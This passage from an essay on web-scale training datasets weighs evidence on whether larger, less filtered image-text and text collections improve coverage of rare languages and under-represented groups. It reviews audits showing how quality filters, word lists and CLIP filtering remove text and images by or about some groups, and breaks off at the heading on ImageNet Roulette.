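The largest published test of this view comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) gathered 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, ten times as many as in the largest dataset reported before. They removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter by quality or language. They then drew random subsets of 10 billion and 1 billion pairs and trained SigLIP models, which are closely related to CLIP, in three sizes on each of the three datasets.

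Each model processed 100 billion examples, going through the full dataset once, the 10-billion set ten times or the 1-billion set a hundred times. Models of the same size therefore used the same amount of computing, and only the variety of the examples differed.

The table gives error rates for the largest model, so lower is better. The images in ImageNet and in COCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs, come mostly from Western countries. Dollar Street shows household items in homes at different income levels in 63 countries, and GeoDE shows objects from six regions of the world. The language tests use 3,600 images with captions in 36 languages.

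| Test | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: name the object | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| COCO: find an image's caption | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Dollar Street: say where the photo comes from | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| GeoDE: say which country the photo comes from | 56.9% | 50.2% | 47.6% |
| Dollar Street: name the object | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| World landmarks: name the landmark | 48.1% | 40.1% | 38.8% |
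| Match images and captions, 28 common languages | 53.4% | 43.1% | 41.8% |
| Match images and captions, 7 rarer languages | 86.6% | 73.7% | 70.9% |

Increasing the dataset from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made no statistically significant difference on the Western tests ($p = 0.9$), but made a significant difference on the tests of cultural diversity ($p = 0.002$). Wang and colleagues conclude that data on this scale is "vital for building truly inclusive multimodal systems".

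The reported figures support a somewhat narrower claim. By far the largest gains on the cultural tests came in guessing where a photograph was taken, after seeing ten labelled examples from each place. A model that does this well has learned how places differ in appearance, but it may still fail to recognise what people there own. On tests of naming objects and landmarks, the last tenfold increase in data improved the largest model's scores by between 0.1 and 1.3 points, similar to its 0.7-point gain on ImageNet. The middle-sized model got slightly worse at naming objects in Dollar Street, with its error rising from 48.1% to 49.0%.

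The evidence from languages is stronger. Telugu has more than 80 million speakers, but only 0.036% of the pages in the dataset were in Telugu, or roughly 360,000 pairs in the smallest dataset and 36 million in the largest. Every model processed 100 billion examples, so each processed about 36 million Telugu captions, and the models differed only in how often those captions repeated. More varied examples clearly helped. Given an image, the largest model picked the right Telugu caption 3.6% of the time when trained on a dataset of 1 billion pairs, 26.9% with 10 billion and 34.7% with 100 billion.

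A large number of examples can still be too few. Maori made up about 0.001% of the pages, or something like a million pairs in the full dataset, yet the largest model's error for Maori was 99.3%, 98.9% and 99.2% on the three datasets. A thousand pictures might be enough for a model to learn a costume, but a language takes more examples because it has a whole vocabulary.

Wang and colleagues also raised each of the seven rarer languages to 1% of the middle-sized model's training data by repeating the examples they already had.

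| Error of the middle-sized model | 7 rarer languages | 28 common languages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion pairs, original mix | 77.1% | 46.8% |
| 10 billion pairs, rarer languages raised | 72.0% | 47.5% |
| 100 billion pairs, original mix | 75.0% | 45.4% |
| 100 billion pairs, rarer languages raised | 70.1% | 45.8% |

Changing the mix of languages helped the rarer languages more than collecting ten times as much data, and it worsened results for the common languages by less than a point. But someone had to choose those seven languages, and the method can only repeat examples the crawl has already found. After its share increased roughly a thousandfold, Maori still had an error of 96.2% when the model searched for an image from a caption.

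Greater scale did little about stereotypes. When the largest model had to label a random ImageNet picture "male" or "female", it chose "male" 85.0% of the time after training on 10 billion pairs and 86.6% after 100 billion. Its tendency to link occupations with gender, tested with pairs such as "nurse" and "doctor", didn't weaken either. Wang and colleagues report that scale narrowed the gaps in accuracy between groups, but the evidence on income is thin. The gap between the richest and poorest homes in Dollar Street fell from 33.0 to 32.1 points for the largest model and rose from 29.8 to 30.4 for the middle-sized one. A larger helping of the same web can add missing people while showing everyone in the same roles as before. (Whether size can correct a skewed sample is a separate question.)

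### What English-only data and quality filters leave out

The argument for larger collections is also an argument against discarding data. The year before the 100-billion-pair study, an overlapping team at Google DeepMind tested the common practice of keeping only images paired with English text (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024, *No Filter*). The team trained models on three versions of an earlier Google dataset: the English pairs alone, the worldwide pairs in their original languages, and the worldwide pairs with all text machine-translated into English. Each model processed 10 billion examples, and the team trained three models per version to measure chance variation. The figures below are accuracies, so higher is better.

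| Test | English only | Worldwide | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street: name the object | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| World landmarks: name the landmark | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet: name the object | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| COCO: find an image's caption | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |

The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto, while the worldwide model identified it correctly. Translation accounts for part of the gain, probably because the tests use English names. Without translation, the improvement on Dollar Street was within the range of chance.

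Accuracy on Dollar Street also rose more for poorer homes than it did on average. The English-only model named 29.9% of objects correctly in homes with a monthly income below $200 and 62.4% in the richest group, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on worldwide translated data reduced the gap to 27.4 points.

A developer who looked only at ImageNet and COCO would choose the English-only data, and Pouget and colleagues think this is why the practice spread. They also found a way to avoid most of the loss. A model trained on worldwide translated data for the first five-sixths of its training and on English data for the last sixth scored 70.3% on ImageNet, almost the same as the English-only model, and 45.9% on landmarks, about two points higher than the English-only model. The reverse order did worse on the two tests combined.

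Results from later models suggest that the conflict is smaller than it first looked. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that a new multilingual model beat its predecessor of the same size on ImageNet (78.2% against 76.2%), on finding COCO captions (68.9% against 64.5%), and on finding captions in 36 languages (50.7% against 29.3%). This shows that a model can improve on ImageNet and COCO while also improving across many languages, but the training method changed along with the data, so the improvement cannot be attributed to wider data alone.

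Quality filters, like language filters, can leave a larger web collection covering fewer people. Wang and colleagues compared three sets of 5 billion pairs: a random English sample, an English set filtered with CLIP, and a set filtered with their own classifier. Compared with the random sample, training on the CLIP-filtered set lowered the average error on Western tests from 23.2% to 22.1% but raised it on tests of cultural diversity from 49.5% to 55.0%. Training on the set filtered with their own classifier raised the cultural error further, to 61.8%. However, the model trained on the CLIP-filtered set labelled random pictures "male" less often than the unfiltered model did, though that rate varied widely during training.

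### Text in hundreds of languages

HPLT, a European academic project, built one of the largest open text collections from 7.2 petabytes of archived web pages. The collection has about 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in almost 200 languages, according to *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025). The table compares it with the project's previous release to show how growth affected the shares of different languages.

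| Language | Tokens in HPLT 2.0 | Tokens in HPLT 3.0 | Share of HPLT 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.9 trillion | 16 trillion | 55% |
| All other languages | 7.2 trillion | 13 trillion | 45% |
| Spanish | 471 billion | 658 billion | 2.3% |
| French | 379 billion | 584 billion | 2.0% |
| Ukrainian | 60 billion | 81 billion | 0.3% |
| Basque | 2.0 billion | 3.2 billion | 0.01% |

In the new release, the share of text in languages other than English fell from 65% to 45%, but the amount almost doubled. Basque gained more than a billion tokens but is still a tiny fraction of the total. The release therefore has better coverage, but its mix of languages probably matches the world's speakers less closely. Part of the growth in English may be repetition, because the team removed near-duplicates less thoroughly in English, Russian and Chinese than in other languages.

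For smaller languages, the amount of text can be a misleading guide to what a model will learn about the people who speak them. Oepen and colleagues found up to 25 languages, many of them African, in which more than half the documents came from biblical websites. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) is broader, with 1,868 combinations of language and script from 96 crawls, but only 203 of these had at least 10,000 documents. In 1,320 of the 1,868, or about 70%, most documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Such text misrepresents a language's speakers, and a model trained on it may learn the grammar but little about how they talk to a nurse, for example.

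Some of the text isn't in the stated language. Builders sort web pages with software that predicts the language, and pages in languages it can't identify are either dropped or labeled as another language. The program used for FineWeb2 can identify about 1,880 of the world's 7,000 or more languages. Penedo and colleagues report that when a small language resembles a large one, pages in the large language sometimes make up more than 90% of those assigned to the small one. They used lists of distinctive words to remove many of these pages. In HPLT 3.0, readers who checked a sample of the "Bosnian" documents found that about two-thirds to three-quarters were in another language, mostly Serbian. Oepen and colleagues found few such errors in most of the 23 languages they checked, but readers still need to check the text in a small language before anyone relies on its token count.

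### Do rare things need exponentially more data?

The main objection to scale is that each improvement requires far more data than the one before. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, animals, scenes and activities, from 27 test sets and counted how often each appeared in five training datasets, including an early LAION collection of 400 million image-caption pairs. They counted a pair only if the caption contained the word and an image-tagging model also found the thing in the picture. They then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, ten of the CLIP type and 24 image generators.

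Performance rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the count. If $f$ is the number of training examples of a concept, then

$$\text{performance} \approx a + b\log_{10} f,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the test. Each tenfold increase in examples adds the same $b$ points. If $b$ is 10, a concept with 100 examples needs 1,000 to gain 10 points, 10,000 to gain 20 and 100,000 to gain 30.

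Putting the expected count $f = Np$ into the formula gives

$$\text{performance} \approx a + b\log_{10} N + b\log_{10} p.$$

A larger $N$ therefore raises performance on every concept by the same amount. The gap between a common concept and a rare one is $b\log_{10}(p_{\text{common}}/p_{\text{rare}})$, which doesn't depend on $N$. With $b = 10$, a concept that appears once in 10,000 pairs stays 30 points ahead of one that appears once in ten million, however large the dataset. Under this rule, scale improves performance for rare groups but doesn't narrow the gap between them and common ones.

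The rule must fail as accuracy approaches 100%, because it can't go any higher. Once performance on common things levels off, performance on rare things can catch up. The results of Wang and colleagues roughly fit this pattern, with scores on Western tests nearly flat from 10 billion pairs onwards and scores on Telugu still improving. So the objection is compatible with the case for scale. More data helps rare groups most once it has stopped helping common ones, but each further step needs about ten times as much data.

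Udandarao and colleagues checked whether something other than frequency explained the pattern. They removed the 50 million training pairs most similar to the test images from a set of 200 million, and the pattern remained. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial pairs with a different mix of concepts. These checks make simple overlap between training and test images an unlikely explanation. They don't rule out that some rare concepts, perhaps including obscure bird species, are also harder to recognise.

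They also found that more than two-thirds of the concepts occurred at almost negligible rates, and that the same concepts tended to be rare across datasets. Correlations between concept counts in the four datasets they compared ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, even though the datasets differed greatly in size and method of collection. Another crawl of the same web will probably have few examples of the same concepts.

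Udandarao and colleagues tested rare concepts directly by collecting 130,000 images of 290 of the least frequent ones, such as the worm snake and the tropical kingbird. Across 40 CLIP models, accuracy on these images was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for larger models, so accuracy on rare concepts depends on more than the number of examples.

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) found that the frequency of individual objects in the training data also predicts how well CLIP handles new combinations of them, which suggests that CLIP learns each object separately. If so, a dataset needn't contain many examples of every combination. The same result for people would be very helpful, because the number of intersectional groups grows quickly as attributes are added. But the study tested objects, and the high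 error rates for darker-skinned women in the 2018 audit of face analysis are a reason not to assume that its result extends to people.

*Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (Han, Moon and colleagues, 2026) examines where in two multilingual models, SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2, the weakness on rare languages lies. On 1,000 images, MetaCLIP 2 found the right caption 78.1% of the time in six common languages and 44.1% of the time in five rarer ones. For SigLIP 2, the figures were 63.3% and 21.7%.

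Both models pass a caption through a stack of layers, and a list of numbers at one position gradually comes to represent the whole caption. Han and colleagues ran Swahili captions through MetaCLIP 2 and, three layers before the end, replaced that list with the list from the same caption in English. Accuracy rose from 22.1% to 69.1%. When they used the list from an unrelated English caption instead, accuracy for the rarer languages collapsed, so the improvement depended on the caption's meaning. Much of the failure therefore lay in how the model processed Swahili text, and the part that processes images could already handle these pictures.

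The swap diagnoses the problem, but it needs an English translation of every caption. As a more practical repair, Han and colleagues retrained only the first few text layers on translations of the same captions. Without new photographs, this raised accuracy on the rarer languages by 9.6 points in one model and 17.1 in the other, with little change for common languages. They don't explain why the models handled the rarer languages badly, and they don't rule out a shortage of text. But the result weakens the claim that only exponentially more web data can help a rare language, at least where good translation is available. They left out Maori because neither of the two language models they tried could translate it well enough.

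## The view that a dataset should be no larger than its makers can document

Larger web datasets include more people, but their makers often can't tell who is included or what the data contains about them. Critics of scale think this is a good reason to collect less. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) make the best-known case for this view in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argue that web text over-represents people who already have the most influence, and that builders should therefore collect only what they can document.

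### How each step narrows who is heard

On this view, people's writing reaches a dataset only if they have internet access, which is more common among young people and in rich countries, and write on a site that the builders use. OpenAI built the dataset for GPT-2, an early language model, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. A 2016 Pew survey found that 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Wikipedia is another standard source, and surveys put the share of women and girls among its editors at 8.8% to 15%.

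Sites that are open to everyone can still drive people away. Bender and colleagues cite research on Twitter users who received death threats and then had their own accounts suspended, while the accounts that sent the threats stayed up. People who move to less-visited sites may be left out of the data altogether. Some older adults in the United States and Britain, for example, discuss age discrimination on their own blogs, and a crawler is less likely to find a blog that few other pages link to.

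The last step is to filter the text. OpenAI trained a program to select web pages for GPT-3 that resembled Wikipedia, books and the pages linked from Reddit. When Google built C4, a large collection of English web text, it discarded every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them about sex. The list includes "twink", a slang word for a young gay man, so the filter removed some pages on which gay people write about themselves.

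Suppose two groups write the same amount, and at each of these four steps (access, participation, crawling and filtering) the second group's text survives 80% as often as the first group's. The second group ends up with $0.8^4$, or about 41%, as much text in the dataset as the first. In general, if $r_i$ is the second group's survival rate at step $i$ divided by the first group's, the final ratio is

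$$R = r_1\,r_2\,r_3\,r_4.$$

Four modest losses add up to a large one. A bigger crawl of the same kind adds text for both groups but does not change $R$.

The evidence for the steps is uneven. The surveys describe who posts on two sites, and the Twitter cases show that harassment drives some people out, but not how many. Bender and colleagues also conclude that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the training data than in the general population. They may be right, but they don't compare how often such views occur in the two, and the age and sex of Reddit's users aren't enough to establish the claim. The filtering step was also largely conjecture when they wrote because, as they pointed out, nobody had measured what else GPT-3's filter removed. Other researchers have since measured several filters, and their audits are now the strongest support for this part of the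 argument.

### Documentation debt

Bender and colleagues say that builders are in "documentation debt" when their dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. While a team is collecting data, somebody knows why it chose each source and what each filter is for, and can easily write this down. Years later, somebody else has to reconstruct those reasons from billions of items, many from pages that have changed or vanished. Bender and colleagues recommend budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only "as much data as can be thoroughly documented" within that budget.

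The rule can be written as a limit on size. Let $B$ be the budget, $c$ the cost of collecting one example and $d$ the cost of documenting it. Then the dataset can hold at most

$$N = \frac{B}{c+d}$$

examples. Scraping has brought $c$ close to zero, so a builder who ignores $d$ can collect almost without limit. A builder who follows the rule finds that $d$ decides the size.

There is no agreed standard for documenting a dataset thoroughly. If a person must look at every item for ten seconds, LAION-5B's 5.85 billion pairs would take about 16 million hours, or some 8,000 working years, so the rule forbids web-scale datasets altogether. If it is enough to describe the sources and examine a random sample, the work hardly grows with the dataset's size and the rule forbids very little. But random samples tend to miss rare items. If LAION-5B contained 3,000 illegal images, a random sample of 10,000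 pairs would have had about a 0.5% chance of including even one.

Documentation usually takes the form of a datasheet, a written record of how a dataset's makers collected it, what it contains and what they intended it for. Timnit Gebru and others proposed datasheets in 2018. Bender and colleagues also want builders to record why they chose the data and to identify the people a model's errors could harm. One example is Sony's datasheet for FHIBE, which disclosed the limits of the dataset's recruitment and self-reported labels.

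A web crawl is harder to document, because a scraped page rarely includes information about its author. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried to document C4. They propose three levels of documentation: where the text came from, what it contains, and what the filters removed. They did this work after C4 was released, so it also tests whether a team can clear documentation debt late.

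They learned a good deal. The website supplying the most text was Google's patent search, and more than a tenth of its patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so machines had probably translated much of that text. Some 51.3% of the pages in a sample sat on servers in the United States. India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many. (Many sites rent servers abroad, so these figures understate what people in both countries write.)

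Dodge and colleagues also linked a model's bias to the text in C4. The question-answering model favoured Jewish people over Arab people when a question gave no grounds for choosing between them. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from the *New York Times* and absent in those from Al Jazeera. This correlation doesn't prove that the text caused the model's behaviour, but looking for it required a copy of the data.

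C4 has 156 billion tokens, and the more recent HPLT 3.0 has about 190 times as many. C4 was small enough to document after the fact, but only partially. The documentation described websites, servers and words, and contained little information about authors.

### What auditors found in image datasets

In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) examined image collections that researchers had used for years without much scrutiny. One, Tiny Images, held 79 million small pictures. Its makers estimated that 23% of them, about 18 million, showed people. Like ImageNet, Tiny Images took its categories from WordNet. These included racial slurs, which became labels on photographs of real people. The dataset's makers withdrew it after the press reported the findings.

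In their audit, Prabhu and Birhane also found that correcting one dataset doesn't correct related ones. A separate dataset from the Chinese company Tencent contained at least 315 of the categories of people that the ImageNet team had rejected, including "bad person" and "orphan".

Some of the people pictured would have been in danger even if their labels had been correct. Some of ImageNet's images for items such as bikinis were photographs that strangers had taken of women on beaches without permission. Prabhu and Birhane could easily use a commercial face-search service to connect such pictures to people's names, including those of teachers, medical professionals and professors. None of the six dataset families they compared contained any images collected with consent. Builders had often relied on Creative Commons licences, which let people reuse a photograph under copyright law but don't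 cover the privacy of the person in it. Prabhu and Birhane therefore want ethics boards to review large image collections before anyone builds them, as they already do for medical research.

Outsiders could at least examine these datasets. They could not inspect Google's JFT-300M, which had over 300 million images and appeared in many well-known papers. Google had never explained what "JFT" stood for.

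Abeba Birhane and others later audited two versions of LAION, one with 400 million pairs and one with about 2.3 billion English pairs. According to Hong and colleagues' summary, both contained significant rates of hateful content, explicit images, stereotypes and racial slurs. The problem persisted in the second version even though it is nearly six times as large. The auditors also gave hypothetical examples in which a CLIP filter would keep an image with an insulting caption and discard the same image with a reasonable one.

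### How a CLIP filter changed who was in the data

LAION's builders kept every image-caption pair whose CLIP score was above a fixed threshold. The standard method in DataComp instead ranks all the pairs by score and keeps a fixed share, usually the top 30%. If other pairs score higher, the cut-off rises and can exclude a pair that would have been kept before.

Hong and colleagues applied this filter to a 12.8-million-pair version of DataComp's 12.8-billion-pair pool. The cut-off was a score of 0.243, and 3.84 million pairs passed. The data didn't record who was in the pictures, so the team had to infer it. They searched captions for words such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "woman". They also ran 100,000 images through Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis software, and analysed the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. As a check, they compared those faces with photographs of 597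 people who had stated their own gender and race. They inferred language and place using language-detection software, the country endings of web addresses and server locations.

Captions with words for gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people passed less often than those with other identity words. Images that Rekognition classified as showing women passed 3.8 percentage points less often than those it classified as showing men. Only about a quarter of these images passed, so an image of a man was about 15% more likely to pass than an image of a woman.

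| Make-up of the data | Before the CLIP filter | After the CLIP filter |
|---|---|---|
| Men's faces per 100 women's faces (Rekognition) | 142 | 164 |
| Men's faces per 100 women's faces (comparison with 597 people) | 126 | 139 |
| Share of captions in English | 35.5% | about 57% |

English captions passed 48% of the time and the filter kept 30% of all pairs, so English rose from 35.5% of pairs to $0.355 \times 0.48 / 0.30$, or about 57%, of what remained. Captions in other languages must have passed only about 20% of the time. This gap is unsurprising because OpenAI trained CLIP on English text, but it is evidence that a CLIP-filtered dataset does not reflect the web's mix of languages. Web addresses from Western countries also passed more often than those from elsewhere. Among English captions, this regional difference was smaller but still present.

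Hong and colleagues call this pattern exclusion amplification, in which a group that was already scarce before filtering also loses a larger share of its data to the filter. For example, among people under 20, girls and young women were more numerous in the images and passed the filter more often. Men were more numerous and passed more often among people over 20, and older women fared especially badly. Rarer languages also tended to have lower pass rates.

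Race only partly fits the pattern. Images that the team's method classed as White made up 66.8% of the faces, yet they passed the filter less often than those it classed as Latino or Black. Those classed as Asian passed least often. Exclusion amplification is therefore a tendency in this filter's results, and a builder has to measure the filter's effect on a particular group to know what it is.

The filter also changed the roles in which people appeared. Captions containing "queen" or "girl" passed more often when they also had words for women, and captions containing "technology" or "career" passed more often when they also had words for men. The filter keeps images and captions that match associations CLIP had already learned, so it can strengthen a stereotype about a group without removing that group.

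These differences show what the filter did to this data, but they don't show that CLIP penalises identity itself, since websites about some groups may have worse alt-text. The filtered dataset has fewer of those people either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Better captions might help if the alt-text is poor, while a different filter might help if CLIP penalises identity.

The filtering also didn't reliably remove what its builders wanted to exclude. Hong and colleagues found 211 sexually explicit captions in a subset of about 400,000 pairs that had already gone through DataComp's safety filter, and 11 of those captions also passed the CLIP filter.

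### Filters for text

The word list used for C4 is the simplest kind of text filter. Dodge and colleagues found that it disproportionately removed pages in African American English and pages discussing gay and transgender people. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) later measured the size of one of these effects, using a program that estimates whether a text is in African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans speak.

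| Pages in C4 | Before the word list | After the word list | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| Pages classed as African American Language | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |

The list of banned words removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those kept, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a banned word. The list therefore also crudely filters out long pages, which seems to have been unintended.

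The list partly worked. Three native speakers of African American Language judged samples of the text with and without the filter, and found less inappropriate or stereotyped content in the filtered version. They still judged 28.9% of the filtered texts unsuitable for a model to produce. However, they hardly agreed on what was inappropriate or stereotyped, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

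A learned quality filter is harder to inspect than a word list. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description. They gave a simple classifier 240 million words from sources assumed to be good (Wikipedia, books, and pages linked from Reddit) and 240 million from a random crawl, and trained it to tell the two apart, which it did with 91.7% accuracy. A page's "quality" is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the page came from the first set.

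They tested the filter on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. The articles suited the test because the writers were all students and a school's location reveals a lot about its neighbourhood. Newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher.

Subject and style accounted for part of this. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, other things being equal, and an article about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by about 9. Gururangan and colleagues also found that the scores didn't correspond to the factual reliability of news sources or to literary prizes. They conclude that no collection of text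 suits every purpose, because any choice of "good" text favours some people's way of writing.

School newspapers are a narrow test, and these schools all used the same website template. But the filter was real, and it favored writing that resembled professional news, even though a student who writes "I" in an article about the school canteen isn't writing badly.

Newer filters have much the same tendency. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on web texts in African American Language and in the variety of English associated with White Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language. In a second test, 11 of the 16 scored transcripts of natural conversation higher than song lyrics and tweets, but few such transcripts exist online for a crawler to find.

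*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports and experiments with the filters they describe. It similarly finds that filters that reduced harmful content also made vulnerable groups scarcer in the data.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), the most recent audit, compares four filters on sentences from Common Crawl. The list of sexual words that C4's builders used flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. It flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women, 47.3% of those mentioning men, and 99.3% of those mentioning Central Americans.

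This comparison includes only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The word list therefore caught 99.3% of the flagged sentences about Central Americans, not 99.3% of all sentences about them. The filters' results also differed. A classifier trained on abusive Reddit posts flagged only 0.4% of the same sentences, and a list of slurs flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than others.

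Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters had flagged, including a sentence about examining a wart, which a toxicity classifier had marked for removal. This suggests that the filters remove a lot of harmless text. The figure can't be used as an error rate for the whole crawl, though, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately picked more sentences on which the systems disagreed, and two students can't represent everyone a filter affects.

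### Does documentation change anything?

Critics of the documentation rule reply that describing a dataset does not change its contents. TIMIT's makers recorded who their speakers were, but most of the speakers were still men. A warning in the documentation also restrains only people who read it and choose to obey it. In CLIP's model card, a datasheet for a model, OpenAI states that any deployed use is out of scope, but builders still used CLIP to filter billions of image-text pairs. LAION's advice to use its dataset only for research was equally ineffective.

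Documentation is often poor, too. *SoUnD Framework*, a 2024 guide to auditing datasets by Díaz, Dev and colleagues, cites research in which practitioners were unsure why they needed documentation and what to record. The guide sorts audit questions into who is in the data, what content it has and how the two are associated. Running every combination would produce too many results to use, so an auditor still has to choose which to run.

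The best answer is that exposing problems in datasets has changed what their builders do. Audits led to the withdrawal of Tiny Images, LAION-5B and MegaFace, a collection of face photographs. Withdrawal is a crude remedy that does nothing about models already trained on the data. Outsiders could also examine these datasets only because their makers had released them, and JFT-300M, which was not released, did not get the same scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act now requires makers of general-purpose models to document where their data came from and how they checked it for bias.

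Examining a filter can also improve it before release. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes a later web collection, reports that its builders checked commonly used lists of banned websites and found popular blogging platforms on them, the kind of sites where the older bloggers in Bender and colleagues' example might write. The builders made their own list of words, weighted by severity, to score web addresses. Deas and colleagues counted 0.12% of the documents in this collection as African American Language, compared with 0.07% in C4. The two collections differ in many other ways, so the new rules may explain only part of the gap.

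### What a smaller dataset leaves out

People who favour scale also object that careful selection loses rare material. Deas and colleagues' figures partly support this objection. The share of African American Language was highest in RedPajama-v2, which was fairly lightly filtered, at 0.18%, and lowest in FineWeb-Edu, whose builders kept only educational pages, at 0.0009% (15,907 of 1.8 billion documents).

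But FineWeb-Edu is large, roughly similar in size to Dolma, another open collection, which has 2.5 billion documents. About 3.1 million of Dolma's documents fell into the same category, and the two datasets' counts differ by a factor of almost 200. The difference came from the rules for selecting pages. FineWeb-Edu's builders selected automatically for one kind of text. Bender and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, that builders seek out communities the web under-represents, with oral histories as a suggested model.

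It is doubtful that anyone can do this for enough people. Collecting with consent was expensive even for Sony, and the gains for Telugu from a tenfold larger web crawl would have been hard to match by commissioning millions of captions. Bender and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that larger language models have contributed to better speech recognition, which helps deaf people by providing captions. They answer that speech recognition can be improved in other ways, and that most of the world's languages don't have terabytes of text to collect. The second point is strong for Maori, where even 100 billion pairs achieved almost nothing, but weaker for languages like Telugu, which have plenty of text on the web but only a tiny share of the total.

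### Guessing who is in the data

Most of these audits depend on software's guesses about people, and that software has faults. Díaz and colleagues separate analyses of the data itself, such as counting a word, from those that rely on another model's predictions, because the second kind can inherit that model's biases. Raji and Buolamwini found in their 2019 audit that Amazon's face analysis had a high error rate for darker-skinned women. The software may have improved by the time Hong and colleagues used it several years later, but they warn that it sorts everyone into "male" and "female" and can't determine how people describe themselves.

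Random mistakes usually make a real difference look smaller. Suppose a program assigns the wrong gender to a fraction $e$ of the people in each of two equally large groups. The measured gap in pass rates is then

$$(1-2e)\times\text{true gap},$$

so with 10% of people misclassified, a true gap of 5 points appears as 4. If the mistakes depend on the same features as the filter's score, they can also enlarge a gap or create one. Hong and colleagues' check on Rekognition has this weakness, because it used CLIP to compare the faces and CLIP was the filter under test. The two methods gave the same gender for 95.4% of the 5,514 faces where the check was confident, which is some reassurance. On race, the check was right for 90.6% of a set of photographs with known answers but for only 65.0% of the Latina women among them.

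Text audits have the same problem. Deas and colleagues' three native speakers found features of African American Language in only 44.7% of the texts to which the program had given a probability of 50% to 60%, and in 23.0% of those above 90%. Many of the texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The speakers thought that 51% of the texts with these features in the filtered version of C4 were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the style to sell things, and one text that resembled the dialect was in Hawaiian Creole. The document counts therefore overstate how much genuine African American Language these collections hold. The 37% lost to C4's word list is a share of the texts that the program classed as African American Language, some of which were spam.

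Auditors can't produce an exact count of who is in a web-scale dataset, because they often have to guess who wrote a text. The evidence that filters treat groups unequally still holds. Several audits with different methods found that filters remove more text by or about some of the same groups, and the audit of school newspapers didn't require guessing about individual writers.

Bender and colleagues raise a problem with audits of language models that more accurate software would not solve. An auditor has to choose which social categories to check before looking for bias. The usual list starts with race and gender as defined in American law and custom, so an auditor who uses it in India could easily miss caste.

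## The view that people have no single correct label

Dataset builders have to choose social categories before an auditor does, when they decide which labels a person can receive. Some critics think no set of labels could be correct for everyone. The best-known case for this view is *Excavating AI*, an essay that the media scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen put online in September 2019 to accompany an exhibition in Milan.

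### The argument of "Excavating AI"

Crawford and Paglen had spent two years looking at hundreds of image collections. They divide each collection into three layers (the whole list of categories, the single category and the single labelled image) and find disputable assumptions in all of them. In outline, their argument runs:

1. Somebody has to draw up a list of categories before anyone can label a photograph.
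2. Every list of categories for people merges some who differ and leaves others out.
3. A person's appearance does not settle their identity or character.
4. So no amount of cleaning can produce a dataset of people that is free of error.

In "Excavating AI", Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen conclude that deleting offensive words or balancing skin tones offers "no easy technical 'fix'". They cite Diversity in Faces, a set of almost a million photographs that IBM assembled after critics showed that its software did badly on darker-skinned faces. IBM balanced the set by skin tone and age and added measurements of the skull, but still sorted everyone into male or female.

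The premise about lists fits ImageNet better than it fits scraped data, where a caption can contain any words, though somebody still chose them. The premise about merging is true, but a coarse label can lose detail without being false. A category for people who wear glasses merges those who are short-sighted with those who wear them for fashion, yet everyone in it may be wearing glasses. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about appearance, which is much more plausible for some labels than for others. Crawford and Paglen partly concede this when they write that nouns range from the concrete to the abstract and from the descriptive to the judgmental, and that ImageNet treated them all alike. But they also doubt that a concept such as "corn" is fixed and universal, a doubt that few people who label pictures of corn would find much of a problem.

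### ImageNet Roulette

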